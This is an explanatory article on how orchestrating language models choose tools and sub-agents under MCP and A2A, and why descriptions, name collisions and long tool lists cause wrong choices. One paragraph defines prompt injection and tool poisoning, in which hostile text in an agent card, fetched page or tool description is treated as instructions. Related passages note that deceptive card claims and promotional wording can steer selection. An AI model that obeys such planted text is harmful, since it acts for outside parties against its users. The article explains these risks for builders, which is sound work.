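# Misrouting and Tool Confusion in Multi-Agent Systems

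## How an orchestrator chooses a tool or an agent

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. By itself it can't send an email or change a calendar, so developers give it tools, which are software functions that the model can request an application to run. An agent is a system in which a model works through a task by requesting one tool after another. Many products now combine several agents. In such a product, an orchestrator, which is a program driven by a model, receives the user's task and decides which tools to call and which parts of the task to give to other agents, called sub-agents. Each sub-agent usually has its own instructions and tools.

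The orchestrator chooses a tool or an agent mostly by reading descriptions of them. Every tool normally comes with a tool description, a short text about what the tool does and when to use it, and sub-agents come with similar texts. The developers of the tools and agents write these texts. Choosing this way can lead to two kinds of error. Tool confusion means calling the wrong tool, or none, when a suitable one was available. Misrouting means giving a task to the wrong agent.

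Two open standards carry much of the traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, lets programs called MCP servers offer tools to AI applications. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets agents find and call one another. In July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers by Ghumare (2026), reports that more than 150 organisations support A2A. Anyone can publish an MCP server, and more than ten thousand are public, so an orchestrator may well be choosing among descriptions written by people who don't know of one another.

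### One request, step by step

Suppose a user types "cancel my meeting with Priya on Thursday" into an assistant with calendar access. Its tools include `delete_event`, described as "Removes an event from the calendar", and `decline_invitation`, described as "Sends a negative reply to an invitation". The right choice depends on who organised the meeting, which isn't clear from the request. The assistant should delete the event if the user organised it, but decline the invitation if Priya did, because otherwise Priya may still expect the user to come.

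Before the model can choose a tool, the application has to find out which tools exist. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), it sends each server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns its current tools. Each entry has a name and an input schema, which formally defines the arguments the tool accepts (for `delete_event`, perhaps a single event ID). The description is optional, though much depends on it. A server can notify applications when its list changes. Under the specification, tool names should be unique within a server, but two servers can use the same name. A user who connects a work calendar and a private one might end up with two tools named `delete_event`, and the application has to tell them apart, for instance by adding a prefix to each name.

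The application then sends the model the user's request together with the tools' names, descriptions and schemas. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide explains that OpenAI's software inserts these definitions into the system message, the block of instructions that precedes a conversation, in a syntax the model saw in training. The definitions take up part of the context, the limited amount of text that a model can work with at once, and customers pay for them as input. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, Anthropic's software similarly builds one system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and any instructions the developer has added. A tool description such as "Removes an event from the calendar" therefore reaches the model as part of the same text as the developer's own rules.

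The model then either answers in words or writes a call, which is structured text containing the name of a tool and its arguments. Developers know this as function calling or tool calling. Writing the call does not change the calendar. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The application reads the call and, if the tool belongs to an MCP server, sends that server a `tools/call` request. The server runs its code and returns a result, which the application adds to the context before asking the model to continue. The loop ends when the model replies to the user without writing another call.

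A single request can therefore involve several choices. In the meeting example, a sensible model would first call a third tool that looks up Thursday's events and returns the organiser's name. With that name in the context, it can easily choose between deleting and declining. If it skips the lookup, it has to guess from the word "cancel".

By default, the model also decides whether to call a tool. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* gives the rule of thumb that Claude calls a tool when the request matches the tool's described capability and the context doesn't already contain the answer. On some models, developers can override this by forbidding tools, requiring at least one, or naming the one the model must use. But several of Anthropic's recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, return an error when a developer tries to force a call. On those models, a developer who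 wants a particular tool used can only offer fewer alternatives or word the instructions and descriptions to make the model likely to pick it.

The MCP specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. In the meeting example, being able to refuse would help only if the user remembered who had organised the meeting when asked to confirm `delete_event`.

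### Choosing an agent

Some multi-agent systems don't need an orchestrator to choose a tool or an agent. *Knowledge Base-Aware Orchestration* (Trombino, Pecorella and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes deterministic orchestration, in which a developer fixes in advance which agents run and in what order, from description-driven orchestration, in which a model matches each task against the agents' descriptions of their abilities. Deterministic orchestration suits work that always follows the same steps. An assistant that has to handle open-ended user requests needs more flexibility, so it usually uses description-driven orchestration.

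Suppose the assistant has no calendar tools of its own and relies on two sub-agents, one that manages the events a user hosts and one that answers invitations. In some software, choosing between these agents means choosing between tools. OpenAI's kit for building agents presents each transfer of a conversation to another agent as a tool. In an example on OpenAI's *Handoffs* page, the tool for transferring to a "Refund Agent" is called `transfer_to_refund_agent`. If the developer has written a description of the agent, the kit appends it to the tool's description. The assistant would choose between tools named something like `transfer_to_events_agent` and `transfer_to_invitations_agent`, just as it chose between `delete_event` and `decline_invitation`.

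OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes handoffs, where a specialist takes over the conversation, from agents used as tools, where the orchestrator remains responsible for the reply. A wrong choice seems easier to correct when the agent is used as a tool, because the orchestrator receives the agent's output before the user does.

The orchestrator in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, chooses a sub-agent by its short description, without reading the detailed instructions the sub-agent will follow. The sub-agent's developer writes a file that must contain a name and a description, followed by the instructions. Claude delegates a task to the sub-agent when the task matches the description. Anthropic explains that the instructions load only when the sub-agent runs.

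Anthropic gives developers somewhat conflicting advice about how long descriptions should be. For tools, it recommends extremely detailed descriptions of at least three or four sentences, and calls them "by far the most important factor in tool performance". For sub-agents in Claude Code, it recommends short descriptions, because all of them take up context. Claude Code shows a warning once they exceed 15,000 tokens in total (a token is a word or a piece of one). Each recommendation is reasonable on its own, but a developer with a great many tools or sub-agents can't fully follow both.

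When the other agent belongs to a different organisation, A2A's equivalent of the tool list is the agent card, a file that the organisation publishes at a fixed location on its website. The card gives the agent's name, skills and address. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) counts 14 fields in the current version, eight of them compulsory. Most are technical, but the name, description, list of skills and provider details contain ordinary prose, and each skill can include sample requests. Ghumare identifies the skills as the part a routing agent reads when deciding whether to send work, and advises developers to treat the sample requests as "closer to product copy than to documentation".

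In the meeting example, the orchestrator would start with the addresses of two outside agents. A2A doesn't prescribe where these come from, so they might be listed in a public registry or in the application's own settings. The orchestrator fetches both agents' cards, and its software puts the prose from them in the model's context. The model picks one agent, and the orchestrator sends it a message asking it to cancel the meeting with Priya on Thursday. The remote agent can reply directly if the job is quick. For a longer job, it opens a task with an identifier and a state that the orchestrator can follow. It can pause the task to ask for more information, such as who organised the meeting. The agent returns any finished output from the task as what A2A calls an artifact, and the orchestrator passes it on to the user.

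A simple tool call has no real equivalent to this exchange. A remote agent may notice that a request is unclear and ask about it, but by then the orchestrator has already chosen it and told it about the meeting.

### The choice as a formula

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, give a formal statement of the choice for MCP tools. They write each tool *t*ᵢ in the available set *T* as

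*t*ᵢ = ⟨nameᵢ, descᵢ, schemaᵢ, implᵢ⟩

where desc is the description and impl is the implementation, the code that actually runs. The model has access only to the first three elements, which together form the tool's visible metadata *M*ᵢ = ⟨nameᵢ, descᵢ, schemaᵢ⟩. Selection is then a function that takes a request *q* and the metadata of the available tools, and returns either one tool or ⊥, the symbol for "no tool". It returns the tool that the model finds most probable:

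*t̂* = the tool *t*ᵢ in *T* with the highest *P*(*t*ᵢ | *q*, *M*ᵢ; θ)

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, the numbers fixed in training. A threshold allows for "no tool", because the orchestrator does not select a tool whose probability for the request is too low, even if that tool is the right one. Wang and colleagues argue that this probability depends mostly on how closely the tool's description matches the request in meaning. In the meeting example, "removes an event" is arguably closer to "cancel my meeting" than "sends a negative reply" is, so the orchestrator could choose `delete_event` for a reason unrelated to who organised the meeting.

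The formula is an idealisation. A model writes its response piece by piece rather than scoring every tool and comparing the results, and one response can contain several calls. The formula also scores each tool on its own metadata, whereas all the descriptions sit in one context and can affect one another. If the developer of `delete_event` adds "For meetings that someone else organised, use `decline_invitation`" to its description, each tool's odds of being chosen change, even though the description of `decline_invitation` is the same as before. The formula is still useful because it shows what the choice depends on and makes it possible to define the errors precisely.

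Let *t*\* be the right tool for the request. Wang and colleagues define two failures:

- **Missed invocation:** *t*\* is in the list but the model selects nothing (*t̂* = ⊥). The assistant tells the user that it has no way to change the calendar, or explains how to cancel a meeting by hand. Wang and colleagues trace this to a description that is too unspecific to match the request.
- **Wrong selection:** the model selects a tool other than *t*\* (*t̂* ≠ ⊥ and *t̂* ≠ *t*\*). The assistant deletes the event when it should have declined the invitation. The usual cause, on their account, is a description so general or ambiguous that the wrong tool comes out as more probable than the right one.

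Choosing the right tool but giving it the wrong arguments is a separate error. The formula doesn't cover it because selection ends once the model has chosen a tool. For example, the assistant might correctly pick `decline_invitation` but mistakenly supply the ID of next Thursday's meeting. MCP requires servers to validate their inputs, which catches some of these mistakes. If a date is in the wrong format or a value is out of range, the server can return an error message that the model can use to correct the call and try again. But validation only finds arguments that are malformed or impossible. The ID of next Thursday's meeting is valid, and so is a call to delete Priya's event, so the server would accept both.

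### The code behind the description

The formula leaves out the implementation because the model never sees it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude receives only the tool schema that the developer supplied and the result that the application returned. A2A makes the same separation between agents. Ghumare describes the remote agent as opaque, meaning that the client has no access to its tools, memory, model or plans. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, present this as a strength, since the client needs only a stable contract for assigning work and following the result. They have a point, because a company can rewrite its agent without breaking anyone else's software and doesn't have to show its code to outsiders.

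Nothing in how the model chooses a tool ensures that the tool's description is true. Suppose a calendar company changes `delete_event` so that it also emails a cancellation notice to everyone invited, but forgets to update the description. The model sees the same metadata as before, so it is just as likely to select the tool and has no sign that anything has changed. Conversely, two tools with identical code but different descriptions can have very different chances of selection. Running the tool may not expose a false description either, because the result is also text from the server, and a result such as "Done" would fit either version of `delete_event`.

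OpenAI suggests an "intern test" for descriptions, which is to check whether a person could use the function correctly with only the information the model has. This is a good way to find gaps, but it doesn't protect against false descriptions, since the intern would believe them too. A2A lets publishers sign their cards cryptographically, so that a client can verify who issued a card and that nobody has altered it since. But as Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out, a correctly signed card can still contain deceptive claims.

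Prompt injection is text from an outside source that a model treats as an instruction. It is possible because the model receives outside text in the same context as its developer's and user's instructions, and may follow a command from any of them. The outside text can be an agent card, or a web page or email that a tool has fetched. In the variant known as tool poisoning, it is a tool's own description or schema, which the model reads before it calls anything.

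## Ambiguous, wrong and overlapping tool descriptions

Most poor tool descriptions are honest mistakes. Developers know what their tools do and forget to include details the model needs, or they write for a server running alone and can't foresee which others a user will connect. In the meeting example, if the description of `delete_event` were only "Manages events", the model couldn't tell whether the tool creates, moves or removes them. "Removes an event from the calendar" is clearer, but it omits that the tool is only for meetings the user organised. If the description wrongly said that the tool notifies guests, the assistant would tell the user that Priya had been notified when she hadn't. Even with a flawless description, the model can choose the wrong tool if a second server has its own `delete_event`, or a `remove_meeting` that fits the request equally well.

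Real tool descriptions often contain very little information. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes PayPal's official description of its `create_invoice` tool, which reads in full "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." A volunteer-maintained server describes `read_mail` as "Retrieves the content of a specific email." Neither description explains when to use the tool.

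### Two tools with the same name

Servers from different developers often use the same tool names. Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025) recorded the tools on 1,470 running servers from two public registries and found 775 tools with colliding names. The name `search` occurred on 32 servers, and `get_user` and `execute_query` on 11 each.

When two tools share a name, the effect depends on the software between the model and the servers. OpenAI's kit for building agents stops with an error. The companies that run the models also reject requests containing duplicate tool names, according to the web page for *Magentic-One*, a multi-agent system from Microsoft Research.

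Other software can send the call to the wrong tool. In *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*, a bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user had connected both GitHub and the note-taking program Obsidian, each with a tool named `get_file_contents`. Calls for the Obsidian tool went to GitHub's, which requires an "owner" argument that Obsidian's doesn't need. The mistake was noticeable because the two tools take different arguments. Two calendar servers might well accept the same arguments for `delete_event`, and then a misdirected call could succeed. In such cases, the model may have chosen the right tool and the application sent the call to the wrong one.

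The usual fix is to give each server's tools their own name prefix, which Claude Code does automatically. *MCP Tool Namespacing and Wall Time Tracking in Codex CLI* (2026) reports that a change on 15 April 2026 put the names of all MCP tools in Codex CLI, OpenAI's programming assistant, into one format. In *CRITICAL BUG*, another thread on Cursor's forum, a user added `_linux` to a tool's name, after which "Claude had no problems calling it".

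These reports don't measure how many wrong calls prefixes prevent, but there is some evidence that prefixes can make agents less successful. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, gave eleven models the same 2,748 tasks with differently designed but equivalent sets of tools, so that any change in success came from the design. Adding a class name before each tool's name made little difference to most of the nine open-weight models, although Qwen3-4B's success rate fell from 77% to 70%. The two closed models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, did relatively poorly with prefixed names. Prefixes are probably still worth using where names collide, but there seems little reason to add them to tools whose names are already distinct.

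Prefixes also don't help when tools have different names that mean the same thing. *The Research*, a page on a personal website, gives the example of a user who says "remember this" to an assistant with two note-taking servers. Prefixes identify each tool's server, but the model still has to choose between `capture_thought` and `capture_note`. Microsoft Research found web search tools with names such as `web_search`, `search_web` and `websearch`.

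If two tools do exactly the same job, either may be fine. Choosing is harder when tools serve the same purpose but keep separate state. For example, Magentic-One with an added GitHub server can handle a GitHub task through its browser, the command line or the server. But switching branches in the browser doesn't switch them on the command line, so a system that alternates between the two can lose track of which version of the code it is working on.

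### How common the defects are

Wang and colleagues, who defined missed invocation and wrong selection, also conducted a much larger survey of MCP servers. They gathered 10,831 servers from GitHub and four online directories (MCP.so, Glama, PulseMCP and Smithery) as of 27 March 2025. A program searched each server's source code for the patterns developers use to register tools, and paired each description it found with the tool's code.

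GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then compared each description with its code and listed the problems. Each problem was added to an existing category if it was similar enough, and otherwise to a new one. Finally, the researchers matched the categories by hand to quality standards from the literature on software documentation. This left four dimensions and 18 kinds of defect. They call the defects "smells", a software engineering term for signs of trouble that aren't necessarily bugs.

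| Dimension | Defects and number of cases |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Wrong parameter meaning (3,449); unclear limits (1,137); undeclared behaviour (931); behaviour that doesn't exist (572); wrong parameter type (203); inconsistent behaviour (72) |
| Functionality | Repeated tool name (7,894); confusing account of the function (3,572); no conditions of use (2,972); confusing conditions of use (1,583) |
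| Completeness | No description of return values (3,093); no description of a parameter (1,285); missing side effects (773); no parameter type (14) |
| Conciseness | Irrelevant detail (2,904); too many technical terms (467); useless qualifiers (324); repeated description of the function (154) |

Repeated names equal 73% of the number of servers, wrong parameter meanings 32%, and missing descriptions of return values 29%. A parameter's meaning is wrong if, for example, the description asks for an event's title but the code expects its ID. Wang and colleagues attribute these problems to a "Code-First, Description-Last" habit, in which developers treat the description as an afterthought.

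The 73% should be read with caution, since Microsoft Research found collisions among only 775 of the 12,643 tools in its survey, or about 6%. The figures differ partly because the 73% counts servers, and one repeated name would be enough to mark a whole server, while Microsoft's figure counts tools. Microsoft's researchers also removed servers with identical features before counting. A shared name causes trouble only if somebody connects both servers to the same application. The other counts depend on the judgement of one small model, and the snapshot dates from four months after MCP's introduction, so they are better as a rough guide to which defects are common than as a measure of MCP today.

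Hasan and colleagues found even worse results in a smaller sample of 856 tools on 103 servers. Three models from different companies scored each description from 1 to 5 on six components: purpose, guidelines for use, limitations, explanation of parameters, length and examples. An average below 3 on a component counted as a defect, and 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one. About 56% failed to state their purpose clearly, and about 89% lacked adequate guidance on when or how to use the tool. The 23 servers maintained by official organisations, including GitHub, PayPal and Microsoft, did not score significantly better than the 80 community servers.

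The 97.1% figure is high partly because the standard is demanding. It counts a description with no good example as defective, yet Hasan and colleagues later found that agents did no worse without examples. The 56% figure matters more, because a model can hardly choose well among tools whose purpose is unclear.

### What poor descriptions do to the choice

To measure the effect of each dimension, Wang and colleagues took ten types of server and had a model write different descriptions for the same code. They compared descriptions that did well or badly on one dimension while holding the others constant. For each type of server, they also generated 100 requests at ten levels of detail, from "Read file." to a full path with an explanation of the problem. They tested only GPT-4o-mini.

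Functionality, meaning a clear account of what the tool does and when to use it, had the largest effect. GPT-4o-mini selected descriptions that did this well 17.8% of the time and descriptions that did it badly 6.2% of the time, a difference of 11.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.8 points for accuracy, 5.9 for completeness and 1.5 for conciseness. Functionality mattered most when the request was brief (14.2 points). The effect of completeness rose from 3.6 points to 8.3 as requests became more detailed.

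The model never sees the code, so the result for accuracy must have come from something other than accuracy itself, perhaps the more specific wording that accurate descriptions tend to have. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the four dimensions aren't fully independent and that improving one may improve another.

They then formed ten groups of five real servers with equivalent functions, such as file access, calendars or databases, and rewrote one server's description in each group to meet their standard. Over 1,000 requests, GPT-4o-mini chose the rewritten server 72% of the time on average, from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems. Random choice among five would give 20%, but the model may have chosen the same servers more or less often than that before the rewriting, so the improvement could be larger or smaller than the comparison suggests.

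The experiments show that wording strongly affects which tool GPT-4o-mini prefers, but they don't show that better wording leads it to the right one. The descriptions in the first experiment all belonged to identical code, and the servers in each contest did equivalent jobs, so there was hardly a wrong choice to make. A description that gets its tool selected for most requests might also get it selected for some it can't handle. Promotional wording exploits the same preference.

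The experiments also don't test the effect of repeated tool names, the most common defect, because Wang and colleagues replaced every name with a random identifier to prevent collisions. Without meaningful names, the model had to rely on the descriptions more than it normally would.

Liu, Tan and colleagues got a very different result when they kept the names and removed the descriptions. Most models' scores barely fell, and Qwen3-4B's rose from 77% to 78%. When they instead kept the descriptions and replaced the names with meaningless identifiers, only the smallest Qwen2.5 model did clearly worse. It seems that a capable model can usually choose the right tool with either a good name or a good description, at least when the tools are distinct and come from one consistent design. If so, descriptions should matter most when the names don't show which tool to use, as in the meeting example.

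### Rewriting descriptions

Official guidance recommends much fuller tool descriptions than most servers provide. Anthropic advises developers to explain what a tool does, when to use it, what its parameters mean and what its limits are, and considers examples less important. Hasan and colleagues based much of their scoring on this advice. OpenAI's function-calling guide, as Microsoft Research quotes it, recommends adding examples and edge cases to correct recurring failures, but warns that examples may make reasoning models perform worse. The MCP project leaves the wording largely to developers.

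Microsoft Research also reports Anthropic's finding that task completion time was cut by 40% after an agent tested the tools of defective MCP servers and rewrote their descriptions. Faster completion doesn't necessarily mean that agents chose the right tool more often.

Hasan and colleagues tested whether rewriting tool descriptions helps agents finish their tasks. They used MCP-Universe, a set of 231 tasks in areas such as finance, navigation and web search. Programs check the outcome of each task against the correct one. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the descriptions. To keep it from inventing examples and limitations, the researchers ran the tools on requests that should succeed and requests that should fail, then gave it the records. GPT-4.1, Qwen3-Coder, GLM-4.5 and Qwen3-Next then attempted the tasks with the new descriptions.

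The success rate rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, but the change varied widely across the 24 combinations of model and subject area. Qwen3-Coder went from 40% to 72.5% on finance, while GLM-4.5 fell from 27% to 18% on web search. Overall, 13 combinations improved and four got worse. The number of steps rose by a median of 67%.

For three of the models, Hasan and colleagues took the "before" scores from an earlier publication instead of rerunning the original descriptions, and they had to replace the web search server. Some of the change may therefore not be due to the descriptions. The cleanest comparison is Qwen3-Next, which they ran with both the original and the new descriptions. Its success rate rose from 15.6% to 21.2%, and it took fewer steps. This is good evidence that better descriptions help, but nearly four in five tasks still failed even though the new descriptions scored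 almost perfectly.

Clearer tool descriptions help partly because the model passes better arguments, even when it chooses the same tool. Hasan and colleagues illustrate this with a tool for historical share prices. Its description includes the phrase "use start and end" but doesn't define either parameter. Asked about a single month, the model falls back on a broad preset period and fetches years of data. With a revised version that has explicit `start_date` and `end_date` parameters and a stated date format, it requests only the dates it needs. The model uses the same tool in both cases, so a test that checked only its choice of tool would have missed the problem.

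Hasan and colleagues found that some shorter combinations of components did statistically as well as the full descriptions, but no combination was best for every model and subject. A developer can sensibly start with the tool's purpose and conditions of use, and add more only if tests with the intended model show a benefit.

### Merging overlapping tools

OpenAI's guide to building agents lists overlapping tools as a possible reason why an agent keeps choosing wrongly, and advises developers to keep tools distinct. Liu, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *ToolScope*, automate this advice by merging the tools that overlap. Their program works in five steps:

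1. It turns each tool's name, parameters and description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds pairs whose vectors are very close (a cosine similarity above 0.82).
2. GPT-4o judges whether the two tools in each pair do essentially the same thing.
3. The program links the matching pairs and treats every connected group as one tool.
4. GPT-4o checks each group and splits it if some members don't belong.
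5. GPT-4o writes a single new definition for each remaining group.

The fourth step matters because links can form chains. If `delete_event` matches `remove_meeting`, and `remove_meeting` matches `decline_invitation`, all three end up in one group, even though deleting an event and declining an invitation are different actions.

The paper reports gains of 8.8 to 38.6 percentage points in correct selection on three benchmarks. These figures are for the whole system, which also searches for relevant tools, compared with simple keyword search. Against a search by meaning, the 38.6-point gain shrinks to 7.9. Liu, Garcia and colleagues also tested merging with the search method held constant and GPT-4o as the agent, which isolates its contribution:

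| Benchmark | Tools before merging | Tools after merging | Correct selection before | Correct selection after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal-Tools | 4,076 | 3,992 | 69.4% | 91.8% |
| BFCL | 400 | 344 | 88.8% | 93.8% |
| UltraTool | 1,885 | 1,408 | 67.3% | 74.3% |

On Seal-Tools, removing only 84 tools raised the score by 22 points. One reason may be that merging changes how answers are scored as well as which tools the model can choose from. The researchers updated the benchmarks' answers to match the merged tools, so choosing either of two duplicates now counts as correct, where previously only one did. If the tools were equivalent, the old scoring was unfair and many of the original "errors" would have been harmless. If GPT-4o merged tools that differ in some important way, the new scoring hides a real mistake. Running the tools would help distinguish these cases, but the experiments covered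 only retrieval and selection. In a working product, somebody would also have to make sure the code behind each merged tool can do everything in its new description.

Merging duplicate tools is different from packing unrelated functions into one tool to shorten the list. Liu, Tan and colleagues tried the second approach by combining all the functions of a subject area into a single tool, with an argument that selects the operation. For example, a calendar tool would take "delete" or "decline" as an argument. Success fell by a median of 19 percentage points across the nine open-weight models. Many failures occurred because models kept calling the old tool names, which no longer existed. Grouping related operations did less damage than grouping operations at random.

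A short instruction can partly fix this. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 77% to 36% with the fully combined tools, but adding a sentence that explained how to call them brought it back to 64%. Training on several tool designs, including this one, raised it to 79%. The training helped much less with kinds of design it hadn't included.

### Renaming tools to suit the model

Small models often call tools that don't exist. Given `delete_event`, such a model might call `remove_event`, a name that may have been more common in its training data. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song et al., 2025) proposes renaming tools to names the model is already likely to produce, which requires no retraining.

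Their method, PA-Tool, shows the model a tool's description and asks it 32 times to suggest a name, with some randomness. Each suggestion *s*ᵢ then gets a score:

φ(*s*ᵢ) = the number of other suggestions *s*ⱼ for which *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ) ≤ 0.2 × ℓ

Here *d* is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one name into the other, and ℓ is the length of the longest suggestion. The name with the highest score, which has the most near-copies among the suggestions, becomes the tool's new name. Parameters get new names the same way. The idea comes from research on detecting whether a model has seen a test during training, which found that models reproduce familiar text with little variation.

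Lee and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Calls to plausible but non-existent tools fell by 80%. On MetaTool, a benchmark for tool selection, Llama 3.2 3B improved from 43.6% to 60.6% at recognising that no available tool was suitable. On another benchmark, RoTBench, Llama 3.1 8B chose the right tool 68.6% of the time, up from 58.1%. However, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 75.1% to 72.6% on tasks that need several tools, and on some tests it did better with names that two human annotators had chosen.

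Larger models probably have less to gain from renaming, since Liu, Tan and colleagues found clear harm from meaningless names only in the smallest model. Renaming is also awkward for anyone who publishes an MCP server. As Microsoft Research points out, a server has no information about which model will read its tools and presents the same ones to every client. The new names therefore have to come from the application, which has that information and can translate each call back to the server's original tool name.

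## Long tool lists and the search that shortens them

An orchestrator can have too many tools, even when each has a distinct name and a good description. Each definition takes up context, and each extra tool is another one the model could pick by mistake. The usual remedy is to search the tools first and show the model only a shortlist, but the model can't choose the right tool if the search leaves it out.

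Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a setup of five MCP servers with 58 tools, whose definitions take up roughly 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. GitHub's 35 tools account for about 26,000 of these tokens and Slack's 11 for about 21,000. Jira would add another 17,000. Anthropic has seen definitions reach 134,000 tokens in its own work.

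### Search errors and choice errors

Missed invocation and wrong selection are both choice errors, in which the right tool is in the list but the model doesn't choose it. A shortlist can also introduce search errors, in which the right tool is missing from the shortlist.

The two can look identical from outside. Suppose Priya organised Thursday's meeting and the assistant deletes the event. The model may have passed over `decline_invitation`, or the search may never have shown it. The difference matters because a longer shortlist tends to reduce search errors and increase choice errors. For a request with one right tool:

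*P*(right call) = *P*(tool is on the shortlist) × *P*(model chooses it, given that it is there)

The assistant's accuracy depends on how often the shortlist includes the right tool and how often the model then picks it. If the shortlist includes the right tool for 90% of requests and the model picks it for 80% of those, the assistant gets 72% of requests right.

### Comparing a shortlist with chance

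Coverage on its own flatters long lists, since a list of every tool always scores 100%. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, propose a measure that corrects for this, called bits over random:

BoR = log₂(*P*obs / *P*rand)

*P*obs is the share of requests for which the shortlist holds at least one suitable tool. *P*rand is the chance that a random shortlist of the same length would. If *K* of *N* tools are shown and *R* of the *N* are suitable,

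*P*rand = 1 − C(*N* − *R*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to pick *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the chance that all *K* random picks are unsuitable. Each bit stands for a doubling, so a search with 3 bits succeeds eight times as often as chance. Zero bits means no better than chance.

Repantis and colleagues apply this to Anthropic's 58 tools, assuming that four of them suit the request. The chance that five random picks all miss is 54/58 × 53/57 × 52/56 × 51/55 × 50/54, or about 69%. A random list of five therefore succeeds 31% of the time, and a search that always succeeds scores log₂(1/0.31), or 1.7 bits. The ceiling falls quickly as the list grows:

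| Tools shown | Chance that a random list succeeds | Score of a perfect search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 3.9 bits |
| 5 | 31% | 1.7 bits |
| 20 | 83% | 0.28 bits |
| 58 | 100% | 0 bits |

A developer could overrate a search that achieves 99% coverage with 20 tools shown, because choosing the tools at random would have achieved 83%. Once coverage stops improving, doubling the number of tools shown reduces the search's advantage over random selection by about one bit.

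The result depends heavily on the assumption that any one of four tools will do. In the meeting example only one tool is right, so *P*rand is *K*/*N*. A random list of 20 then succeeds 34% of the time, and a perfect search still scores 1.5 bits. If a task needs all four tools, finding only one is hardly a success. The measure can use a stricter rule for success, but the 58-tool example doesn't.

Zero bits means only that the search hasn't narrowed anything down. The model may still choose well. Repantis and colleagues connect low scores with Anthropic's observation that wrong tools and wrong parameters are the most common failures, but the formula doesn't take the model into account. Their test of accuracy used newsgroup posts instead of tools. When they gave a model 100 posts instead of 10, its accuracy at a classification task fell from 66% to 50% with one search method and from 68% to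 58% with another. With only 50 questions per setting, this is modest evidence that clutter lowers accuracy, and the evidence about tools is indirect.

### How many tools to show

Most systems show an agent the same number of tools for every request. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, trained a small program to choose the number each time. It goes down the search results one tool at a time and decides whether to stop. If the list contains the right tool when it stops, the reward is −log₂ *P*rand, where *P*rand is the chance that a random list of the same length would contain that tool. Otherwise the reward is zero. With 500 tools, the reward for success is about 7 bits for a list of three and about 2 for a list of 100, which favors stopping early.

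The researchers tested the program on collections of 20 to 3,251 tools. On 370 functions from the BFCL benchmark, it covered 90.3% of requests with about seven tools on average, while a fixed list of 50 covered 90.8%. This is a large saving, but it was measured with a keyword search that often ranked the right tool low. With a search by meaning, the program stopped after 1.4 tools on average and covered 85.0% of requests, while showing five tools every time covered 97.5%.

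A fixed list also did better overall on ToolBench, where the program had to find one right tool among 50 candidates drawn from the 3,251. A list of five tools included the right one for 64.7% of requests, while the program's lists, which averaged 4.4 tools, included it for 61.9%. When the right tool ranked sixth to twentieth, beyond the reach of a five-tool list, the program found it 16.7% of the time, or in about 13 of the 600 requests. But it missed the right tool in about 30 others, where that tool ranked second to fifth and the program stopped before reaching it.

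The researchers retrained the program with a larger penalty for each extra tool, which made its shortlists much shorter. To test whether shorter lists help the model choose, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the shortlists for 120 BFCL requests and required it to pick exactly one tool for each request.

| Shortlist | Average length | Right tool present | Claude chose it when present | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
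| Always one tool | 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Length chosen by the program | 2.2 | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| Always five tools | 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Shorter lists reduced choice errors, but they caused enough search errors that five tools still came out ahead, by two requests in 120.

When the right tool was on the list, the difference in Claude's choices was larger on medium-difficulty requests, where the search ranked that tool second to fifth. Claude chose correctly 76.8% of the time with the program's lists and 60.9% with the fixed list of five tools. But the program's lists contained the right tool for only 62.3% of these requests, so Claude was right on about 48% of them overall, compared with 60.9% for the fixed list. There were only 23 such requests, and those for which the program's lists included the right tool were probably easier.

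Some of Claude's errors may have been harmless. The researchers pooled functions from separate test questions, so the collection includes both `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`, and only one counts as correct. On this evidence, a developer who is unsure how many tools to show should probably show a few too many rather than too few.

### Similarity search

The most common way to make a shortlist is similarity search. Software turns each tool's documentation into a vector in advance, much as ToolScope does to find duplicates. When a request comes in, the software turns it into a vector too and returns the tools whose vectors are closest. This is fast even for tens of thousands of tools. Keyword search, the older method, ranks tools by the words their documentation shares with the request.

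Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy*, tested keyword and similarity search on ToolRet, a collection of 7,615 requests and 43,215 tools they assembled from more than 30 datasets. Many requests need several tools, and a search counts as complete only if all of them are in the top ten results. The best similarity search, NV-Embed-v1, was complete for 32% of requests, compared with 22% for a standard keyword search and only 19% for ColBERT, which does well at finding documents.

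Shi and colleagues offer two explanations. Requests share few words with the documentation of the tools they need, and the search models learned to find passages of text instead of tools. The meeting example shows the first problem, since "Cancel my meeting with Priya on Thursday" shares no words with "Sends a negative reply to an invitation".

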